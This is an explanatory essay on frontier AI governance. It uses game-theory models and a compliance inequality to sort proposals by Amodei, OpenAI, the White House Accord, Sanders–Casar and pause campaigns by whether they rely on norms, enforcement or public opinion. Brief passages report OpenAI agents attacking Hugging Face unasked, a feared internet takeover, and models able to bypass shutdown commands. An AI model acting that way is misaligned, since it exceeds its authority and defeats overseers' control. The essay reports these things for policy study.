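# Norms, Enforcement or Public Opinion: What Makes Frontier AI Governance Work

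## What are the three mechanisms, and how can one tell which a proposal relies on?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them. Its governance is the set of rules, institutions and habits that shape how companies and states build and release those models. Besides law, this includes voluntary standards, industry norms and the practices of individual companies, all of which Schiff (2026) counts as governance in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*. Every governance proposal assumes some reason why developers or governments would go along with it even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The reason may be that they share a norm, that somebody would enforce the rule, or that the public would insist.

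A developer is a company or state project that trains frontier AI, and there are few of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the four whose heads, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, agreed in September 2026 that frontier AI may be advancing too quickly for safety measures to keep pace. In China, Alibaba has announced a plan to reach artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work), with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

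Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down at any time. But a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have reason not to go first. According to Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?*, if OpenAI spends another six months testing its next model while Anthropic or Google carries on at full speed, OpenAI could lose its technological lead. OpenAI and Anthropic also face pressure from their plans to sell shares to the public and from a White House that does not want to lose ground to China.

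### Norms, enforcement and public opinion

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, upheld by conscience, reputation and peers rather than by legal penalty. For example, no law requires customers to queue in a bakery, but anyone who pushes in gets stares and perhaps a remark. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains norms in terms of expectations. A customer prefers to queue as long as she expects others to queue and believes they think she should too. If enough people start pushing in, she stops expecting others to queue and no longer prefers to do so herself. Any sanctions are informal, ranging from gossip to ostracism.

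Enforcement means either detecting a breach and penalising it, or physically or legally preventing the conduct. A traffic warden penalises bad parking with a fine, and a bollard on the pavement prevents it. Both work even on drivers who don't care what the neighbours think.

Public opinion is what the people of a country want done, as shown in polls, votes, protest and purchases. It works indirectly. For example, parents who are angry about fast cars outside a school slow the traffic by pressing the town council until it builds speed bumps. Informed public opinion is narrower, covering only the opinions people hold after learning the main facts and the arguments on each side. In this example, informed parents would have seen the accident figures and heard why ambulance drivers dislike speed bumps.

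### Two games

Two games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, show when a norm could be enough. The first is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

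In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two developers replace the suspects, and each chooses between holding back and racing. Higher numbers are better, and developer A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

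In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Unlike in the first table, mutual restraint is worth more to each side than beating a rival who held back.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to hold back if B holds back (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing course alone. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

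If we treat the numbers as amounts, we can calculate how confident A must be that B will hold back. In the stag hunt, if A thinks this has probability *q*, holding back is worth 1 + 3*q* to A on average and racing is worth 2 + *q*, so A holds back if *q* is above one half. If the value of mutual restraint rises from 4 to 10, the threshold falls to one eighth. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the general point that the further mutual restraint is above mutual racing in value, the less certainty each side needs and the less perfect the checking of promises has to be. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*q* for holding back and 2 + 2*q* for racing. Racing is worth 1 more at every value of *q*, so A does better to break its promise even if it is certain that B will keep its own.

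That is why shared expectations can suffice in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Norms can still have some effect in the prisoner's dilemma, because breaking one can lower a player's payoff. Bicchieri argues that social norms turn games of this mixed kind into coordination games, provided that each person expects enough others to follow them. Suppose that a developer that races while its rival holds back loses 2 through shame and lost staff. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2, below the 3 for mutual restraint, and the first table becomes a stag hunt. But a developer that expects its rival to race feels no such shame, so racing is still its best choice. If a regulator instead takes 2 from any developer that races, racing yields 2 when the rival holds back and 0 when the rival races, while holding back yields 3 and 1. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so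 neither developer has to trust the other.

### Which game describes AI?

Some of the disagreement about this is over quantities. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive both games from one model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline path or an accelerated path that puts less into reducing risk. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of succeeding first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

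A country that accelerates against a rival on the baseline path therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2 (illustrative figures), the gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10, but mutual restraint becomes stable if *c* is 40. Mutual acceleration is also stable however large *c* is, because a country whose rival is already accelerating loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too. This last result depends on assuming that one reckless country is as dangerous as two.

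The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is pessimistic. It argues that the first-mover advantage is so large that Washington and Beijing can both understand the technology to be unsafe and still be more afraid of the other getting it first. Katzke and Futerman start from nearly the same premise but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would overpower a great power's military, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. A race would also invite a pre-emptive attack, and winning could concentrate so much power at home that democracy might not survive. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and race only if it believes the other will. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

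The stag hunt reading is persuasive for a government that believes in the danger as firmly as in the prize, but a government that believes only in the prize is still in the prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues build their analysis on this difference, because a state in their model acts on how bad it thinks losing control would be. Their preprint describes four possible "worlds". In the first, both states pause, and in the second, both race. In the third, both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will not. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the laggard uses the opportunity to race. The boundaries between these worlds depend on an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, a figure that is drawn from surveys of researchers and is far from settled.

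Companies are a different case because much of what a disaster would destroy does not belong to them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed of development at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm runs ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing is when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be an equilibrium, much as in a stag hunt.

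By their algebra, two firms that are level with each other and with safety do better pacing together than racing together once the hazard of racing exceeds the profit growth that pacing gives up. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 50% a year, and safety moves at 60% of top speed. Pacing then gives up 20 points of growth, so the firms must perceive a hazard of about 20% a year before pacing together is more profitable. That threshold is high in a fast-growing industry. Secrecy further discourages pacing, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

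Repetition might make cooperation easier. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) observes that when the same players interact many times, the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. But retaliation requires another round, and Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as the end of the game. In their repeated version, cooperation is easiest to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and developing carefully brings large benefits in the meantime.

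Mistaking either game for the other has drawbacks. *The Role of Cooperation* notes that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt. A rule built for the harder game would therefore work in the easier one, but it might also do harm there. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race for AI supremacy, finds that private and common interests conflict only under specific conditions, and that regulation imposed blindly may not have the intended effect.

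### A condition for compliance

The games can be boiled down to one inequality, which is this reference's own illustration and not a result from the literature. A developer complies with a rule when

*r* + *pF* ≥ *g*

Here *g* is what the developer would gain from a breach, *r* is what it would lose through a bad conscience, departing staff and a damaged reputation, *p* is the chance that somebody catches and penalises it, and *F* is the penalty. Norms work through *r* and enforcement through *pF*.

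Suppose *g* = 10, *r* = 4 and *F* = 20. If *p* is 0.2, *r* + *pF* is 4 + 4 = 8, which is less than *g*, so the developer breaks the rule. If *p* is 0.4, the sum is 4 + 8 = 12, and the developer complies. The threshold is *p* = 0.3. Because *p* and *F* multiply, a large fine adds nothing if nobody will impose it, and perfect detection adds nothing without a penalty, except that exposure may raise *r*. Schiff reports that, in the wider literature on regulation, monitoring is often thought ineffective without sufficient incentives or punishments.

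A developer's gain *g* from a breach depends on its circumstances. In the stag hunt table, a breach against a restrained rival gains 3 − 4 = −1, so the condition holds even without a penalty or shame. In the prisoner's dilemma table, the gain is 1 whatever the rival does, so the left side must exceed 1. Prevention also lowers *g*, because a developer that cannot get the chips for a forbidden model gains nothing by planning one.

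Public opinion has no separate term because it works mostly by changing the others. Voters can push a legislature to raise *F* or to pay for more inspectors, which raises *p*. Customers and recruits who turn away from a company raise its *r*, and its own employees can too. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his stock options had vested, he wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that his posts drew more than 100 million views. In the worked case, raising *r* from 4 to 6 would be just enough to secure compliance at *p* = 0.2.

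### The removal test

A recalcitrant actor is a developer or state that would break a rule if it expected to gain by doing so. The term describes an actor's situation more than its character, since even a scrupulous company can become recalcitrant once *g* is large enough. The removal test for a proposal is to take away one mechanism and ask whether the least willing actor would still comply. If not, the proposal relies on that mechanism, even if it is presented as relying on another.

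In the case with *p* = 0.4, where the developer complies by 12 to 10, removing enforcement leaves only *r* = 4, and the developer breaks the rule. Removing the norm leaves only *pF* = 8, and the developer again breaks the rule, so the scheme relies on both. At *p* = 0.5 the expected penalty alone is 10, which is enough, and the norm is needed only as a backup. The test for public opinion is how the other terms would change if voters lost interest. If the inspectors' budget would shrink and *p* would fall from 0.4 back to 0.2, the scheme also relies on public opinion.

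The least willing actor matters more than the typical one because a single holdout can undo the restraint of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player is better off defecting whatever the other does, while the other would cooperate if the first did. The second player can see that the first will defect, so both defect, even though the second was willing to cooperate.

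The test is most useful when a proposal looks like one mechanism but depends on another. For example, stationing outside inspectors inside a company looks like enforcement. But if the company can remove them whenever it likes, *p* lasts only as long as the company's goodwill, and the arrangement relies on a norm.

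## Which mechanism does each leading proposal rely on?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan that starts with outside inspectors of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks every developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developers intend. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

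Amodei has two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, AI has begun to speed up its own development by helping to build more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. But he believes an extra year or two of alignment research with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

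### Voluntary steps first, government later

The embedded evaluators depend on a norm for their access. Anthropic committed to admitting them without any law requiring it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, as Singh reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the regulator can fine the bank or revoke its licence. An evaluator who finds a breach at Anthropic can only report it, which may raise *r*, the guilt and reputational damage, but leaves the penalty *F* at zero.

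Amodei's plan therefore moves from a voluntary commitment to government enforcement. He calls on governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's commitment. He also says that some forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and will need government support, since competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as collusion. In those cases, the state would have to permit a norm before it enforced anything. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's essay links to, also begins with voluntary steps and asks for government action later. Its signatories have some power themselves, because they may leave a developer that ignores them.

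Altman put more weight on the voluntary part. He wrote in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before it began, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He saw international coordination as the clearest need for government. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied to Amodei's essay with three words of agreement. Neither reply endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

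The bluntest objection is that slowing down is not enough. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) repeats his earlier advice to stop the car. He objects to the content of developers' promises, so his objection would apply even if every developer kept them.

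### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It states no consequence for companies that do not comply. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026), which describes a norm.

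With no penalty attached, the auditor's findings can matter only through *r*, and only if they reach people whose opinion the company cares about.

Amodei welcomes the Accord but argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, as InfoCom reports in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A signatory that breaks its commitments also has little reason to fear the White House. A week before the signing, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

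### Pachocki's common limits

The Accord doesn't specify how anyone would tell that a developer had gone too far. In a 22 November essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are tools that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

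Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/4 the next. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04, so the perplexity is about 2.8. The model is about as uncertain as if it had to pick from 2.8 equally likely tokens.

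Pachocki published scores that OpenAI had previously kept private. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, an OpenAI model began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity falls from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.0 in the range where he expects these capabilities.

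An advantage of a cap on perplexity over a cap on computing power is that it would account for gains in efficiency. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of chips, so a cap on computing power gradually becomes less effective. A staff member of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, made this point in a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

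Comparing companies is harder, because each splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 104 (the sum in the formula before dividing by *N*, with its sign reversed). If the first company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second's into 160, the first model scores 104/130 = 0.80 and the second 104/160 = 0.65. A limit at 0.70 would stop the second company and let the first continue, although their models are equally good. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any limit.

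Dividing by the number of words would fix this example, since both models would then score 1.04. OpenAI staff responded to the criticism by saying that such an adjustment was not hard. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

The choice of text is a harder problem to solve. OpenAI's scores come from parts of its internal codebase that it kept out of training. Rivals cannot test their models on that code unless OpenAI shares it, and if it did, they could train on the code and lower their scores. A neutral body could test every model on a secret set of texts, but the developers would first have to agree on that body and give it access to their models.

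Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. Pachocki acknowledges this, as Mint's *Explained* reports, and adds that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that minimum, small improvements in the score would accompany large gains in ability. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit based only on perplexity would therefore have reflected almost none of the progress between them.

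In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could also game the measure by worsening a model's predictions in ways that barely affect the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could do this on purpose, but thinks most other measures are easier to game. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models. He points out that under a limit on finished models, research would continue and better methods would accumulate, ready for use as soon as anyone broke the agreement.

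Pachocki's proposal relies on norms by the removal test, because without the "shared norms" he writes of, nothing would hold a developer back. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he does not say what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the plan.

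Publishing the scores could still help in a stag hunt, where each side holds back if it is confident enough that the other will. A developer that sees a rival's score staying above the limit has a reason to stay above it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer would learn from the same information only how much of a lead it could gain.

### Altman and Brockman's post

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned Pachocki's suggestion into company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.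 Altman and Brockman argue for limiting even a perfectly aligned system, because one far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

They also explain why the limits must be shared. OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and it says that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A player in the first table of the previous section would have the same complaint after holding back and getting 1 while its rival got 4. Shared standards would solve the problem only if the rival kept to them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

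In an earlier post, *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI compared shared safety principles among developers to building codes and fire standards. This comparison supports the case for enforcement more than the case for norms. Builders follow fire codes partly because they believe in them, but also because an inspector can refuse to let anyone occupy the building.

The 30 November post also has a democratic element, since it leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed that people around the world democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a process for this. Until someone does, developers will set those bounds for everyone else.

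### Amodei's five principles for a law

On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to his September essay. He still believes in what he calls a race to the top, in which good practice by one company puts pressure on the rest. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost every time, he says, those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is a norm working through *r*, and recruitment suits it because developers compete for the same few people. The blogger thezvi suspects that some candidates name the practice to please Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

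But Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The sequel therefore outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, built on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
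- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models and audit companies. An authority could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- After a large advance in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor. The authority could extend the wait.
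- An authority could also block training or deployment when a model reached a capability threshold without safeguards to match.

Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Companies would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had followed the rules.

Amodei has asked for enforcement all along and offered voluntary steps while waiting for it. In June, before the voluntary steps of the September essay, Anthropic published a framework that called for what its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes as "regulatory authority with teeth". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that an agency would have had the power to block or withdraw models, much as the American aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. The rules would have covered developers that train models with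 more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

The newest part is the wait before a new model helps to build the next. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. A better model speeds up research, which produces a still better model sooner. A compulsory delay in each cycle limits how fast this can happen. It would also give researchers time to study each model before relying on it.

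Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research. Häggström calls this hopelessly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

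Without enforcement, Anthropic has adopted a wait only a sixth to a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days it says it believes in. This short wait is an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer. Still, if the company that proposed the rule waits only this long voluntarily, a less willing rival would probably not wait at all. The proposal therefore relies on enforcement, and on detection in particular, because outsiders cannot see which model a company uses for its own research. Without embedded evaluators or some other form of inspection, *p* would be close to zero and a developer could ignore the wait unnoticed.

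Critics disagree about whether the plan is too weak or too strong. According to thezvi, its weak point is the quality of the checks. A developer could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. The largest developers also already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes nothing unless somebody can act on the results. Amodei's essay proposes giving an authority that power, but it is an outline, and much would depend on how a statute defined an unacceptable risk.

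Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that Amodei says a great deal about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also suspects that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post. Thresholds like those in Anthropic's June framework weaken the concern about newcomers, because they would exempt a small company until it had spent or earned a great deal. His concern about officials is harder to dismiss. Amodei's answer is that the authority must follow clear procedures, but he has yet to spell them out.

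### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, as the Associated Press reports in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to bypass a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

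The penalties are the heaviest in any of these proposals. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action to dissolve a company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business.

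Penalties this large can deter a company even if the chance of punishment is small. Suppose a developer has no conscience and no reputation to lose, so that *r* is 0. It would gain 10 from a breach and lose 1,000 if a court dissolved it. A 1% chance of dissolution is enough to offset the gain, because 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. But a government may hesitate to destroy one of its country's most valuable companies, and if the company expects it to hesitate, the threat loses most of its deterrent effect. The prison terms may be more credible, and they give an engineer or executive a personal reason to refuse an illegal order.

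The ban's scope also depends on how superintelligence is defined. According to the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it is an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill summary that MeriTalk cites sets a lower threshold, covering a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under this wording, a model that only matched people at many tasks would be illegal. A developer would have good reason to contest that definition in court, and the outcome could decide whether the ban applied to existing systems.

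By the removal test, the bill relies on enforcement, because it does not depend on developers' goodwill. Its sponsors have little faith in that goodwill. Sanders' office points out that AI companies had said they would halt development if it outpaced their safeguards, and complains that none had taken meaningful steps to back that up.

Amodei objects that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful companies can build it safely. The bill addresses the concern about authoritarian states by directing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but an American statute cannot make another country agree. thezvi notes that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included every relevant country would be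 good.

The bill needs public support to become law. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won the November elections. Democrats won and take control of Congress in January, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Trump can still veto the bill. A rule may therefore need voters to get it adopted, and then inspectors and courts to make developers obey it.

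### Proposals that begin with the public

The Statement on Superintelligence gives the public a more formal role. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the statement in October 2025.

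Public opinion in this proposal is a condition for lifting the ban, but it does not make anyone obey the ban in the meantime. If the public lost interest, that condition would go unmet and the ban would continue, at least on paper. Without enforcement, a developer that wanted to build superintelligence could go ahead. By the removal test, the statement relies on an enforcer that it does not name.

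It also doesn't define its condition of strong buy-in, which could mean a majority in a poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum, in one country or in many. Leaving these details out makes sense in a short text meant to attract many signatures, but a working law would have to settle them. The law would also have to specify whether opinions must be informed, since people might agree to superintelligence for its medical benefits without having heard the case against it.

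PauseAI and ControlAI both rely on public opinion to get governments to adopt rules that would work through enforcement. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and helps people contact their representatives. It wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems. ControlAI, a non-profit with roots in Britain, briefs legislators, asks them to publicly support binding rules and gives constituents tools for writing to them.

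This lets them answer the complaint that a protest cannot stop a determined developer, because the protest only has to persuade a legislature to do so. But until a law or treaty takes effect, an uncooperative developer faces only embarrassment and perhaps some lost customers. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Casar made a similar point about Amodei's sequel on the day it appeared, writing that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

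### The proposals side by side

In this table, "norm", "enforcement" and "public opinion" have the meanings that the previous section gave them.

| Proposal | Who must comply | Why they would | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | Frontier developers, and later other states | Norm at first, then law and agreements between governments | Embedded evaluators | A report by the evaluators, but no penalty |
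| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Norm | An external auditor and a board committee | No stated consequence |
| Pachocki's common limits | Developers that agree to them | Norm | Nobody named, though OpenAI publishes its own scores | No stated consequence |
| Altman and Brockman's post | Every frontier developer | Norm | Nobody named | No stated consequence |
| Amodei's five principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Enforcement | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | An authority can block training, internal use or release; liability for careless harm |
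| Sanders–Casar bill | Any person or company under American law | Enforcement, once voters and Congress have secured the law | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Dissolution of the company; up to 20 years in prison |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Anyone who would build superintelligence | Enforcement by an unnamed authority, until the public and scientists consent | Nobody named | No stated consequence |
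| PauseAI and ControlAI campaigns | Developers, through their governments | Public opinion to secure a law or treaty, then enforcement | Whoever the law or treaty appoints | Whatever the law or treaty provides |

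## When have norms restrained a dangerous technology, and when have they failed?

Four of these eight proposals rely on norms, at least at first, and norms have a mixed record with earlier technologies. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biologists kept to a voluntary moratorium on some genetic experiments in 1974, but in 2018 one scientist made gene-edited babies despite a broad consensus against it.

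### How norms arise and spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a life cycle of norms with three stages. In the first, advocates try to persuade governments that something they take for granted is wrong. Henry Dunant, for example, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, afterwards campaigned for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. He helped found what became the Red Cross, and the campaign led to the first Geneva Convention.

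If the advocates win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and enters the second stage, a cascade in which other states adopt it quickly. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach its first twenty countries, all of them under strong pressure from their own campaigners. Some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, including countries without such pressure, partly because governments wanted to look legitimate and fit in with their peers. In the third stage the norm becomes a habit, and hardly anyone thinks of breaking it.

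Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance campaign against alcohol didn't, though it involved many of the same people as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink report that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm, though nobody has a theory of why. Norms seem to do better when they are clear and specific, or when they prohibit bodily harm to innocent people, especially if the chain from cause to harm is short.

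Which states join also matters. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. Support for the landmine ban grew from 60 states in May 1997 to 124 that December, even though the United States stayed out. The ban still saves lives in Angola even if the United States keeps its mines in Korea. In frontier AI, two of the leading developers would already make up a third of the field. But if any developer can build a dangerous system alone, all of them are critical, and a cascade that misses one may achieve little.

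A norm's effect is hard to see in behaviour alone, because people often obey it for other reasons too. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look for the justifications people offer. When the United States explained at length why it needed landmines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them.

### The non-use of nuclear weapons

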